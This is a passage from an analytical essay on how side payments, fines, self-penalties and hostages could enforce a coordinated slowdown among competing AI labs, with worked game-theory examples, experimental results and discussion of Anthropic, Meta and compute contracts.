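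Player 2 could also offer less than 3. If the players may offer only rewards, only one pair of offers meets Qin's conditions for both players to stand by them, with player 1 offering 4 and player 2 offering 2. The payoffs are then 5 and 7 instead of 7 and 5.

Player 1 still prefers 5 to the 3 it would get from mutual defection. But if it would get 6 from mutual defection, as a lab confident of winning a race might, player 1 would be worse off under the arrangement and would refuse to take part. Fines avoid this problem because nobody pays anything while both players cooperate, so the payoffs stay at 7 and 5.

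The player with the stronger temptation to defect receives the larger reward. The lab most eager to race would therefore be paid the most for not racing, which gives every lab a reason to exaggerate its eagerness.

Making offers in turn also creates a problem for whoever goes first. Goranko and Turrini give a dilemma in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. To persuade its rival to cooperate, the first player has to promise more than 3. That would leave it with less than 2 even if it defected, so it does better to offer nothing and keep the 3 from mutual defection. Goranko and Turrini's remedy is a conditional offer, a reward of 3 that takes effect only if the other player promises 3 in return.

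If the players are different enough, rewards and fines may both fail. Qin proves that both fail, for example, when one player's gain from defecting is larger than either player's loss from cooperating with a defector, and the other player's gain is smaller than both losses. A race between a trailing lab with a lot to gain from defecting and a leader with little to gain might fit. But Qin assumes that each player sets its own offer, and labs that negotiated one contract together would have more options.

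### Fines that cancel out

With three players, it matters who receives the money from a fine. In another of Fligler's examples, three players get 7 each if all cooperate, and a lone defector gets 8. If all three defect, they get 3, 4 and 2 respectively. A player who alone switches from there to cooperating gets 1 less, which would leave them with 2, 3 or 1 respectively.

Each player now promises to pay a fine of 2 for defecting. A lone defector gets 6 instead of the 7 from cooperating, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium. But suppose all three defect, and player 1 pays player 2, player 2 pays player 3, and player 3 pays player 1. Everyone pays 2 and receives 2, so the payoffs are 3, 4 and 2, the same as without a contract. A player who switches to cooperating neither pays nor receives a fine, because in this example the two remaining defectors pay only each other. Switching therefore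 still lowers that player's payoff by 1. This makes universal defection a second equilibrium, and players who expect it have no reason to cooperate.

Raising all the fines by the same amount does not help, because the larger sums cancel out too. One player would have to promise a fine that is more than 1 larger than the fine it receives. Nobody has an obvious reason to volunteer, and the three cannot share the burden equally, since each would then have to promise more than the next one round the circle.

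The example depends heavily on the rule that two defectors pay each other. Fligler includes this rule to limit how much a lone cooperator profits from being the only one who pays nothing. If every defector instead split its fine equally between the other two players, a player who switched to cooperating would collect 1 from each of them. Player 1 would then get 4 instead of 3, and universal defection would no longer be an equilibrium. So only some systems of fines have this fault, though Fligler also shows that equal splitting can let two players arrange a breach and share the fine.

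### What happens in experiments

In 1999, James Andreoni and Hal Varian became the first to test rewards on real people in a prisoner's dilemma. In their game, mutual cooperation paid 6 to one player and 7 to the other, and mutual defection paid 3 and 4. In theory the players should have offered each other rewards of about 4 and 3. Cooperation rose from 26 percent of choices without rewards to about 50 percent with them.

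Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) ran a larger test at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*. They held nine sessions of 16 participants each. Each of three games had two sessions that allowed rewards and one that did not. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners. In the sessions with rewards, both players began each round by choosing a sum to pay the other for cooperating. They then saw both offers and decided whether to cooperate. In game 1, the two players earned 40 and 52 cents if both cooperated, and 28 and 24 cents if both defected. A player who cooperated while the other defected got 8 cents.

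| Experiment | Cooperation without rewards | Cooperation with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 26% | 50% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The increase is large in every game but well short of what the theory predicts. Even when the sizes of the two offers should have led to cooperation, both players cooperated only 54 percent of the time in game 1, 60 percent in game 2 and 29 percent in game 3. Part of the reason is that such offers turned these games into coordination games, in which mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In game 3, the players also had less to gain from cooperating.

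Players also cooperated more when the reward offered clearly outweighed the gain from defecting than when it only just matched it. Equal offers worked best. In game 1, they led to mutual cooperation 77 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for offers that widened the gap between the two players' final payoffs. This suggests that shifting gains from one player to the other may stop the deal from working, not just annoy the loser.

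The participants were mostly strong students, and they were playing for cents. Each game had only two players, who could offer rewards only for the other's cooperation, so they could not use the manoeuvres that Jackson and Wilkie describe. A company's lawyers would be less restricted. The experiments are good evidence that people understand and respond to rewards, but weaker evidence about what labs would do if they could write any contract they liked.

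### Payments between AI labs

Apart from the clause in OpenAI's charter about helping a careful rival, no frontier lab appears to have publicly offered to pay another to slow down.

In the three-lab example, each lab could promise a reward to each rival that paces. A lab that paces then collects two rewards, and together they must exceed the 3 it would gain by racing alone. Each promise therefore has to be above 1.5. The effect of larger promises is less straightforward:

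- Between 1.5 and 2, universal pacing is an equilibrium but so is universal racing. A lab that paced while both rivals raced would get less than 5 even with its rewards.
- Between 2 and 4, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. But a new one appears, in which two labs race and pay the third to pace. With promises of 3, the two racing labs get 11 each and the pacing lab gets 7.
- Above 4, pacing is the dominant choice for every lab.

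If all three labs pace, each pays out what it receives, so the promises cost nothing. But real labs would not gain equally from racing, so the net payments would go from the labs with the least to gain to those with the most. If being the only lab to race would add a tenth to the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has reportedly sought, its rivals would have to pledge more than $140 billion between them to outweigh that gain.

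A lab paid to cooperate could spend the money on chips and researchers for its next model, or be better placed to race when the agreement ends. Because the money strengthens a rival, the payer may lose more than the amount it transfers, whereas the models of side payments assume that it loses exactly that amount and the recipient gains the same. The contract could require the recipient to spend the money on safety research, but that would free up money it had already planned to spend on safety.

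Fines paid to rivals also finance them, but in this case the effect is partly useful. A lab pays only if it breaks the agreement, and the money goes to the labs that kept to it. A lab that would have to finance its competitors as well as lose the money has a stronger reason not to race. But the other labs receive the money just after a rival has started racing, when they have the most reason to race themselves.

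Competition law is another obstacle. Jackson and Wilkie show that side payments can support price fixing between two firms that sell the same product at the same cost. Each firm promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts the agreed price, so neither gains by undercutting. A contract in which labs pay one another for slower development has much the same structure. Charness and colleagues see their own results as a reason for lawmakers to worry about collusion. A regulator would have to decide whether slower development benefits the public, as it may by making AI safer, or harms it, as higher prices do. An agreement backed by self-penalties would raise the same question, but at least no money would pass between competitors.

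### The case for payments

The chief advantage of side payments is that they waste nothing. Goranko and Turrini note that a payment redistributes the total in any outcome without changing it. Suppose one of the three labs races alone despite a fine of 4, which it pays in equal parts to its rivals. The racing lab gets 9 and the others get 8 each, for a total of 25. If it had to destroy the 4 instead, it would still get 9, but the others would get only 6 each, for a total of 21. The difference is largest where breaches are common or where an auditor sometimes finds a breach that never happened. With side payments, the money goes to the labs that a real breach would have harmed, but this also gives them a reason to want their rival found guilty.

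Payments can also compensate a lab that would lose by slowing down, which a threat to destroy money cannot do. And they may help if the race is a matter of trust. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Without payments, they can get stuck on B. With payments, only the better equilibrium survives, because either player could use a promise to steer the game away from B. (This holds for two players. With three or more, the worse equilibrium survives too.)

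A fine owed to a rival is also hard to cancel. A lab that has broken the agreement would like the fine waived, but the labs due to receive the money would lose by agreeing. As Jackson and Wilkie observe, there is no other transfer that all the players would prefer at that point, so renegotiation cannot undo the promise. If the contract required the lab to destroy the money instead, its rivals would lose no money by waiving the penalty.

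## Penalties that destroy the defector's own payoff

The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma could agree, before the police question them, that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years in prison. This self-penalty would back their promise to stay silent. The extra years would benefit nobody, and neither suspect would serve them if both stayed silent.

Economists call this kind of loss "burning money", but they mostly use the phrase for a player who burns money in public before a game starts, to show the others what it is about to do. Such a signal cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma. A self-penalty also differs from a hostage or a bond, which its owner puts at risk in advance.

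### Burning money as a signal

*Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) starts from the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but disagree about how. The game theorist Eric van Damme had come up with a similar example a few years earlier. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
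| **Up** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

(Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are both Nash equilibria. Player 1 prefers (Up, Left), which gives it 5 instead of 1, while Player 2 prefers (Down, Right).

Suppose player 1 can burn 2 units in front of player 2 before they choose. If player 1 burned the money and then chose Down, it would get at most −1, whereas choosing Down without burning anything would give it at least 0. So if player 2 sees player 1 burn the money, it can conclude that player 1 will choose Up. Player 2 then chooses Left, and player 1 gets 5 − 2 = 3.

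Player 1 can secure 3 by burning the money, so if it keeps the money it must be hoping for more than 3. Down never pays more than 1, so player 2 can conclude that player 1 will choose Up in this case too. Player 1 therefore gets the full 5 just by having the option to burn the money. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means treating what a player has done, or has chosen not to do, as evidence of what it will do next.

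Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that, in a class of two-player games, a player with the option to burn money in small enough amounts gets its favourite outcome. That outcome must already be an equilibrium in which either player would lose by deviating alone, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Universal pacing is not an equilibrium in the three-lab example, and a lab cannot make it one by burning money beforehand, because the money is gone whatever the lab does next. If its rivals pace, a lab that has burned 2 gets 8 by pacing and 11 by racing, so it still gains 3 by racing. OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale has the same limitation.

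If the race is a stag hunt, universal pacing is already an equilibrium, and a signal might help the labs reach it. Ben-Porath and Dekel consider two players who get 9 each if both cooperate and 6 each if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the other gets 7. If only one of them can burn money, forward induction leads both to cooperate. If both can burn 1.5 at the same time, forward induction no longer guarantees cooperation. Each player may believe that being the only one to burn money is the only way to get the other to cooperate, in which case both burn it and neither cooperates. Any frontier lab can make an expensive public gesture, so the one-sided version is not very realistic.

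Forward induction is also hard for people. Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that players given the option burned money only about 6 percent of the time. The first player also had an advantage in a control version, where they chose between two identical games instead, so the advantage seems to have come from moving first and not from forward induction. It disappeared when Huck and Müller presented the game as a single table of payoffs. Clearer explanations can help. When experimenters taught people a similar game with pictures and practice rounds, players burned money in over a third of the rounds, and their opponents then gave way more often.

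Fligler describes losing contracts as in line with the mechanism that Ben-Porath and Dekel proposed. In both, nobody receives what a player gives up, and nobody gives up anything if all the players reason as the theory predicts. But their signal changes only what the other player expects. It helps one player get its preferred equilibrium, which in the battle of the sexes leaves the other with a payoff of 1 instead of 5. A losing contract lowers the payoff from one particular choice, so it can create a new equilibrium.

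A lab that has signed a contract penalizing it for racing only has to see that the penalty would exceed its gain from racing. It does not have to interpret its rivals' earlier sacrifices, so the disappointing experiments on signals are weak evidence against self-penalties.

### Hostages and bonds

In economics, a hostage is something valuable that a person puts at risk to guarantee a promise. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the extreme example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can give the kidnapper a reason to trust him by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has never done such a thing, by doing it now in front of the kidnapper.

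*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) models an employer deciding whether to train an employee, who may then take the new skills to another company. After the training, the employee gets T by leaving and R by staying, where T is larger. The employer can foresee this and will not pay for the training. But if the employee first posts a hostage worth more than T − R to him, and loses it if he leaves, he does better to stay. The employer is then willing to train him, so the employee gains by posting the hostage voluntarily.

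Who benefits from a forfeited hostage depends on what the hostage is. The employee might agree to repay part of his training costs if he quits early, which would be a side payment because it compensates the employer. Or he might buy a house near the job, so that leaving would require him to move again, with no benefit to the employer. The house would affect his choice in the same way as a self-penalty.

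A hostage differs from a losing contract mainly in timing. The owner of a hostage hands it over or ties it up at the start, which makes the promise easier to believe because nobody has to extract the money later. But this is costly even if everyone complies. A lab that put $10 billion in escrow when it could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere would give up $500 million a year. Raub mentions several other drawbacks, including lawyers' fees, less freedom to adapt if circumstances change, and the risk that whoever holds the hostage will not return it.

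A losing contract avoids these costs by leaving the property with its owner until a breach, but someone then has to collect it from a lab that has just broken an agreement. A lab could combine a losing contract with a hostage by placing money in escrow, with instructions to destroy it if the lab races. This would probably be the most convincing form a self-penalty could take.

Posting a hostage may also reveal something about the person posting it. An employee who expects a better offer next year is less likely to buy a house near his current job. The economist Oliver Williamson distinguished this screening effect from the hostage's binding effect. The binding effect matters more for a safety agreement. In Raub's model, even an unreliable employee may gain by posting a large enough hostage and then keeping his promise. The employer therefore can't tell from the hostage whether the employee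 was already reliable, but no longer needs to know.

### How a losing contract works

With six extra years for anyone who confesses, the suspects' payoffs become:

| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 10, 10 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other suspect stays silent, a suspect now gets 10 by staying silent and 5 by confessing. If the other confesses, silence gives 1 and confession gives 0. Silence is the dominant strategy for both, so mutual silence, with payoffs of 10 each, is the only Nash equilibrium. Both suspects serve one year instead of five, and neither serves the extra six years.

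Without the contract, a suspect gains 1 by confessing if the other stays silent and 5 if the other confesses. A penalty above 5 therefore makes silence the better choice whatever the other does, so neither suspect needs to trust the other. A penalty between 1 and 5 makes mutual silence an equilibrium, but mutual confession remains one too. With a penalty of 3, a suspect who expects the other to confess still gets 3 by confessing and only 1 by staying silent. The contract has then turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the suspects must trust each other to reach the better result.

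Fligler generalises this to any number of players. When each player has two choices, the penalty for defecting is

*r* = max [*u*(defect, *s*) − *u*(cooperate, *s*)] + ε.

Here *u* is the player's payoff without the contract and *s* is what the other players do. The maximum is the player's largest gain from defecting across everything the others might do, and ε is any positive amount. Fligler sets ε to 1 by convention, assuming that a one-unit difference is enough to change a player's mind, which gives the suspects' figure of 5 + 1 = 6.

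Whatever the others do, a player who defects gains at most the maximum in the formula and loses slightly more than that to the penalty. Cooperation is therefore dominant for every player, so everyone cooperating is the only equilibrium. Cooperating carries no penalty, so the players get the same payoffs as they would by cooperating without a contract.

The result does not require a prisoner's dilemma. It holds in any finite game where the players agree on which outcome they want and no other outcome has a larger total payoff. (It concerns players who change their choices one at a time; for a narrower class of dilemmas, Fligler also proves that no group can gain by defecting together.)

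### The penalty in the three-lab example

A racing lab's gain depends on how many of its rivals race. The last column gives a racing lab's payoff if it has signed a contract with a penalty of 9.

| Rivals that race | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing | Gain from racing | Racing with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| One | 6 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Two | 1 | 5 | 4 | −4 |

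The largest gain from racing is 8, so any penalty above 8 makes pacing dominant. With a penalty of 9, a lab that paces gets 10 instead of 4 if both rivals pace, 6 instead of 5 if one races, and 1 instead of −4 if both race, so universal pacing is the only equilibrium.

If all three labs sign the same penalty, the result changes with its size as follows:

- Below 3, all three labs race, as they would without a contract.
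- Between 3 and 4, universal pacing is an equilibrium, but so is universal racing.
- Between 4 and 8, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, but two labs may race while the third paces.
- Above 8, every lab paces whatever it expects the others to do.

Penalties between 4 and 8 are the most likely to mislead whoever drafts the contract, because the contract may look safe even though two labs could still end up racing. With a penalty of 5, a lab that raced alone would get 8 instead of the 10 it would get if all three paced, and if all three raced, each would get nothing. But if two labs each expect the other to race and the third to pace, both will race. They get 9 each after penalties, and either would drop to 6 by pacing. The third lab gets 1 and would get 0 by racing. All three would prefer universal pacing, but none can raise its own payoff by switching alone.

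Rewards must also total more than 8 to make pacing dominant. The labs have to pay these rewards when everyone paces, whereas they pay nothing under a losing contract that works.

Not all the penalties need to be above 8. If two labs have committed to penalties above 8, both will pace whatever happens. The third lab knows this and would gain only 3 by racing, so a penalty slightly above 3 is enough to stop it. Fligler notes the same possibility for two players but sees no benefit to the player who takes the smaller penalty, since nobody pays in equilibrium. A real lab might well benefit from a smaller penalty if it had much less money to put at risk than the others.

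Making the race a stag hunt does not reduce the penalty needed to make pacing a dominant strategy. In the version where a lone racer gets 9, a lab has no reason to race if both rivals pace, but it still gains 8 by racing if one rival races. The penalty must therefore exceed 8 for pacing to be the lab's best choice whether or not it trusts its rivals.

### More than two speeds

A real lab can do more than pace or race. It might run slightly over the agreed speed, or skip some safety tests but not others. Fligler therefore lets each player have several choices, ordered from most to least cooperative, and gives each its own penalty. The penalty for choice *k* is

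*r*ₖ = *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … + *g*ₖ + εₖ,

where *g*₂ is the most a player can gain by moving from choice 1, full cooperation, to choice 2, whatever the others do. Likewise, *g*₃ is the most it can gain by moving from choice 2 to choice 3, and so on. The small extra amounts ε must grow with each step.

Suppose a lab can choose a safe, a fast or a reckless speed, and gains the following by speeding up:

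| | Rivals are cautious | Rivals are reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **From safe to fast** | 3 | 1 |
| **From fast to reckless** | 1 | 5 |

The largest gain is 3 from the step to fast and 5 from the step to reckless. With extra amounts of 1 and 2, the penalties are 3 + 1 = 4 for fast and 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 for reckless.

Penalties of 4 and 7 make the safe speed dominant. Going from safe to reckless gains the lab 4 against cautious rivals and 6 against reckless ones, so a penalty of 7 would deter it. But comparing each speed only with the safe one is not enough for Fligler, who wants the contract to keep working for players who cannot choose full cooperation, perhaps because of a budget or a regulation. An AI lab might be in this position if it had promised a customer a new model by a certain date.

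Suppose the penalty is 4 for going fast and 7 for being reckless. A lab that could not keep to the safe speed would then lose only 3 more in penalties by being reckless than by going fast. If its rivals were reckless, it would join them, because the gain of 5 from doing so exceeds the extra penalty. Raising the penalty for recklessness to 10 makes the extra penalty 6, so the lab stays at the fast speed. Fligler proves that setting penalties by adding up the steps in this way always leaves one equilibrium, in which every player cooperates as much as it still can.

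A flat penalty for any breach would be much worse than a graduated one. A lab that went slightly over the limit would incur the full penalty, so it would face no further penalty for going as fast as possible. But a graduated scale would require the labs to define several speeds precisely, when they have not yet agreed on one.

### Which problems with side payments disappear

In the game where cooperation gives player 1 a payoff of 7 and player 2 a payoff of 5, rewards could leave player 1 with less than 6, while a losing contract keeps the payoffs at 7 and 5. Player 1 can gain at most 2 by defecting and player 2 at most 4, so their penalties are 3 and 5. If mutual defection gave player 1 a payoff of 6, it would still gain 1 from the contract, but its penalty would have to rise to 5.

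Under this system, the lab most eager to race would face the largest penalty, whereas rewards would have given it the largest payment. It would no longer have a reason to exaggerate its eagerness, but it would have some reason to understate it, since a lab that claimed to have little to gain from racing might face a penalty too small to deter it.

Fines paid to the other players also keep the payoffs at 7 and 5, but with three players they can cancel out. In the earlier example, fines of 2 left the players' payoffs from universal defection unchanged at 3, 4 and 2. If each player has to destroy the 2 instead of paying it to the others, universal defection gives them 1, 2 and 0. A player then gains 1 by switching to cooperation, so universal defection is not an equilibrium.

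A player's penalty cannot cancel out because it depends only on that player's own choice and affects only that player's payoff. This also makes the contract simpler, since a losing contract with two choices needs only one number per player, while fines among several players need rules for dividing each fine in every possible case. An auditor has to establish whether a lab raced, but not how much it harmed each rival.

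Self-penalties also sustain the efficient outcome in Jackson and Wilkie's public goods game, where binding payments could not. A player gains 2 by not contributing if the other player contributes, and 1 if the other doesn't contribute either. If each player destroys 3 of its own payoff when it fails to contribute, both contribute and each gets 2.

The trick that undermined the payments does not work here either. A player that can only burn its own money can still commit itself to holding back, but it has no way to pay the other to contribute alone. In this game the other player would then contribute nothing, and both would get 0. (In other games, a player may profit from binding itself not to cooperate.)

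In Fligler's scheme a formula fixes the amounts, so each player decides only whether to sign. Labs would avoid the long negotiation over who pays whom, though they would probably argue just as hard about the formula's inputs.

Because no money changes hands, a self-penalty also does not finance a rival's next model. A lab that destroyed $10 billion of its own money would have less to spend on chips and researchers, while its competitors' budgets would stay the same. Competitors might still benefit from its weakness, so they would have some interest in seeing it found guilty, though this interest should be smaller than if they also received the $10 billion. Fligler's model leaves this interest out because it assumes that a penalty has no effect on any other player.

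### What the contract takes for granted

The formula works only if whoever sets the penalty knows the payoffs, including those in situations that may never arise. In the three-lab example, the gain of 8 occurs when exactly one rival races. Someone who overlooked that case would see only the gains of 3 and 4 and might set the penalty at 5, which could still allow two labs to race. For real labs, the gain from racing would depend on future profits and on how close a lab thinks it is to a breakthrough, and the lab would know far more about both than anyone else.

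The penalty also has to depend on the lab's actual choice, so someone must be able to see whether the lab raced. And it has to be certain. If a lab expected only a 50 percent chance of paying a penalty of 9 for racing, the expected penalty would be 4.5, which is back in the range where two labs may race. False alarms would sometimes force even a lab that paced to burn money.

False alarms also explain why nobody would want an unlimited penalty. If mistakes never happened, a lab that meant to keep its promise could safely offer to destroy everything it owns. The simplest hostage model likewise puts no limit on a hostage's value, which Raub considers implausible because real hostages seem to be limited in value. In a fuller model, a hostage's value has an upper limit only if its owner might lose it through bad luck.

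Lastly, the contract needs an outside agent. A side payment requires this agent to make one player pay another, while a losing contract, as Fligler notes, requires it to collect what the player forfeits or keep it from the other players. Instead of destroying the money, the agent could give it to someone whose gains don't matter to the labs. A foundation that funded the penalized lab's own safety research would be a bad choice, because the lab would get part of its penalty back.

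### Experiments with hostages

Laboratory experiments can meet all these conditions, because the experimenter sets the payoffs, sees every choice and can carry out every penalty. They can therefore show how people respond to such commitments when enforcement works.

*Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) sets out when a hostage, meaning a pledge that a player loses by defecting, should produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and reports several experiments that tested these predictions. A companion paper, *Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993), tested further scenarios. Reviewing this and later work, Raub concludes that people trust and cooperate considerably more when a lost hostage compensates the injured player.

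A drawback of self-penalties is that they compensate nobody. In Raub's model, compensation is necessary only if there is a large enough risk that things will go wrong without anyone cheating. Otherwise, it is enough that the hostage deters its owner from cheating. Real players, however, may want insurance as well as a reason to believe that the other side will cooperate. One compromise would be to destroy most of a penalty and pay the rest to the labs that kept to the agreement, but this would bring back some of the problems of side payments.

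Getting people to post a hostage can also be difficult. In another experiment, 216 people played two-person prisoner's dilemmas in which they could post hostages. They consistently posted a hostage and cooperated only when doing so was both an equilibrium and the choice with the best worst-case result. Extra costs of posting a hostage deterred many of them, and a bonus for posting one did not change how much they cooperated.

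If a lab alone signed a self-penalty of 9 and both its rivals then raced, its best choice would be to pace, and it would get 1 instead of 5. A cautious lab that judged contracts by their worst case would therefore refuse to sign unless the penalty took effect only once its rivals had also signed.

The finding about costs favours a plain losing contract over money in escrow, since signing a contract doesn't tie up any property. But the participants could rely on the experimenter to carry out the penalties, whereas labs would have no such assurance and might insist on escrow despite its cost.

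## Labs that would lose by slowing down, and labs that bind themselves to race

A lab has a reason to sign a self-penalty if it does better when every lab slows down than when every lab races. All three labs in the example do, since each would get 10 instead of 5. A lab that expected to win the race might not, and its rivals could not compensate it by burning their own money, because nobody receives money that is burned. A lab can also use a self-penalty against an agreement, by promising to burn its own money if it slows down.

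### An agreement that needs a payment

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which burning money is not enough. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Player 2 does better with A whatever player 1 does, so player 1 chooses A too. Both get nothing, although they would get a total of 7 if both chose B.

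Player 2 could make (B, B) an equilibrium by promising to burn 2 if it chose A while player 1 chose B. But it has no reason to make this promise, because it would lose 3 at (B, B). Player 1 can't fix this by burning money, since player 2's payoff would still be −3. To make (B, B) worthwhile for player 2, player 1 has to pay it more than 3. If player 1 pays 6, it ends up with 4 and player 2 ends up with 3.

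Being able to make payments doesn't guarantee fair compensation, however. (B, B) becomes an equilibrium as soon as player 2 gets more than −2 from it, so player 1 might offer only 1.1. Player 1 could also promise to burn 3 if both players chose A, which would make B its better choice whatever player 2 did. Player 2 would then choose B, because B would give it −1.9 and A would give it −2, and it would end up worse off than if nobody had promised anything.

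A lab with a large lead could be in player 2's position. Suppose the leader would get 12 and its two rivals 2 each if all three labs race, while each lab would still get 10 if all three pace. Pacing raises the total from 16 to 30, but the leader loses 2, so it will not sign. Each rival gains 8 and could pay the leader 1.5, which would leave the leader with 13 and each rival with 8.5.

### Which labs might lose

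A leading lab has the most to lose from slowing down if it is close to a decisive lead. Anthropic published a prospectus for a sale of shares in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI build its own successors, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A speed limit on self-improving AI would restrict that plan. But the claim only shows that Anthropic expects to lose if it slows down while its rivals keep going. A lab that expects this could still gain if every lab slowed down.

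Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. If so, a leader needs no compensation. Whether he is right probably depends on how the slowdown is designed. If every lab slows down in the same proportion, the leader stays ahead, but followers may object because they have to wait longer to catch up. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, the leader may object because followers can close the gap while it waits.

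Meta is the obvious example of a follower. Its Muse models reached the frontier in October 2026, about a month after Amodei called for a slowdown (Forlini, 2026). An agreement that froze the labs' positions in September would have kept Meta behind.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the idea at the time. He argued that competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026), and said that safety was up to each company (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Thinking a slowdown unnecessary is different from expecting to lose by it, but the first can lead to the second. The 5 that each lab gets from universal racing includes the chance of a catastrophe, so a lab that thinks a catastrophe unlikely would put its own figure higher, perhaps above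 10. Such a lab would want compensation even if it had no lead and no hope of one.

A slowdown would probably also hurt some of the labs' suppliers and investors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", and a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent. A self-penalty offers nothing to these suppliers and investors, on whom the labs depend.

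### Compensation other than cash

The labs could compensate one another through the terms of the agreement. They might let a leading lab release a model it had already trained, or let a lagging lab catch up before its limit took effect. Neither concession would give a rival money for its next model, though both would allow some extra development.

They could also trade computing capacity, which competitors already sell to one another. Anthropic's contract with Google, which has its own frontier lab, requires Anthropic to pay a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Google could waive the minimum while both companies paced. This would still be a side payment, because Google would lose money, but it would only relieve Anthropic of a cost that pacing had created.

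Compensation in kind may be no easier legally. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and the agreement could look worse if one competitor did another a favour in return for slower development. A government could avoid part of this problem by compensating the losers itself, for instance with contracts to buy their existing models. Taxpayers would then be paying some of the world's richest companies to be careful, which would be hard to defend politically.

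### Promising not to yield

Geffner and colleagues show how a player can misuse a binding promise in a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In their version, player 1 promises to pay player 2 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. The last column shows what happens if player 1 promises to burn the 20 instead.

| Player 1, player 2 | No promise | Player 1 would pay 20 | Player 1 would burn 20 |
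|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Swerve, straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 | −19, 2 |
| Straight, swerve | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Straight, straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Without a promise, the total payoff is highest when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. This outcome is an equilibrium, in which player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. Once player 1 has promised to pay 20 if it swerves, it gets −19 by swerving when player 2 goes straight and −10 by crashing, so going straight is now its dominant choice. Player 2 can see this and swerves. Player 1's payoff rises from 1 to 2, player 2's falls from 2 to 0, and player 1 never has to pay the 20.

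Switching to burning does not change this result, because Player 1's threat depends only on its own payoffs, which are the same in both columns. Any sum above 11 would work.

Burning the money makes the threat harder to undo than promising it to player 2. Player 2 could cancel a promised payment by promising to hand the 20 back, but it cannot return money that player 1 has destroyed. To make player 1 swerve, player 2 would have to offer more than 9 of its own money, which exceeds the 2 it would gain. If player 2 made the same kind of threat at the same moment, both would go straight and get −10.

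This trick requires a player who would yield to a determined opponent. In the three-lab example no lab would yield, since a lab that expects both rivals to race gets 5 by racing and only 1 by pacing. A real race might be different if a second racing lab made a catastrophe almost certain. Each lab would then want to be the one that had visibly bound itself to keep racing.

A negotiation over the speed limit might resemble Chicken even if the race does not. Suppose two labs both prefer any limit to none, but one wants a high limit and the other a low one. If both insist, they get no agreement. A lab could promise to forfeit a large sum if it accepted any limit other than the one it wanted, leaving its rival to give way.

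### Compute contracts

AI labs have already made large binding commitments to buy computing capacity. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases from cloud companies, and it must pay much of this however little its customers use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

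A lab that commits to paying for extra computing capacity whatever it does has a stronger incentive to race, because the capacity is most useful for racing. This differs from burning money before a prisoner's dilemma, which buys nothing and has no effect on the players' choices. Suppose that racing requires extra capacity that costs 2, and that the payoff of 13 for racing alone already subtracts this cost. If the lab has agreed to pay the 2 in any case, racing alone still gives it 13, but universal pacing gives it 8 instead of 10, so its gain from racing rises from 3 to 5. The contract therefore has the same effect as a self-penalty of 2 for pacing, and it raises the penalty on racing needed to make pacing dominant from just above 8 to just above 10.

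How much this applies to Anthropic depends on what else it could do with the computing capacity. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. A slowdown would mostly affect the research and development spending. Anthropic could use some of the idle capacity for safety research or to serve more customers with its existing models, which would reduce the penalty for pacing.

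The commitments might also threaten the company's survival. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would need about seven years of revenue to cover $475 billion. If slower development meant slower growth, pacing might eventually leave Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers. The danger is greater if Anthropic paces alone than if every lab does, because its customers could leave for a competitor's better models.

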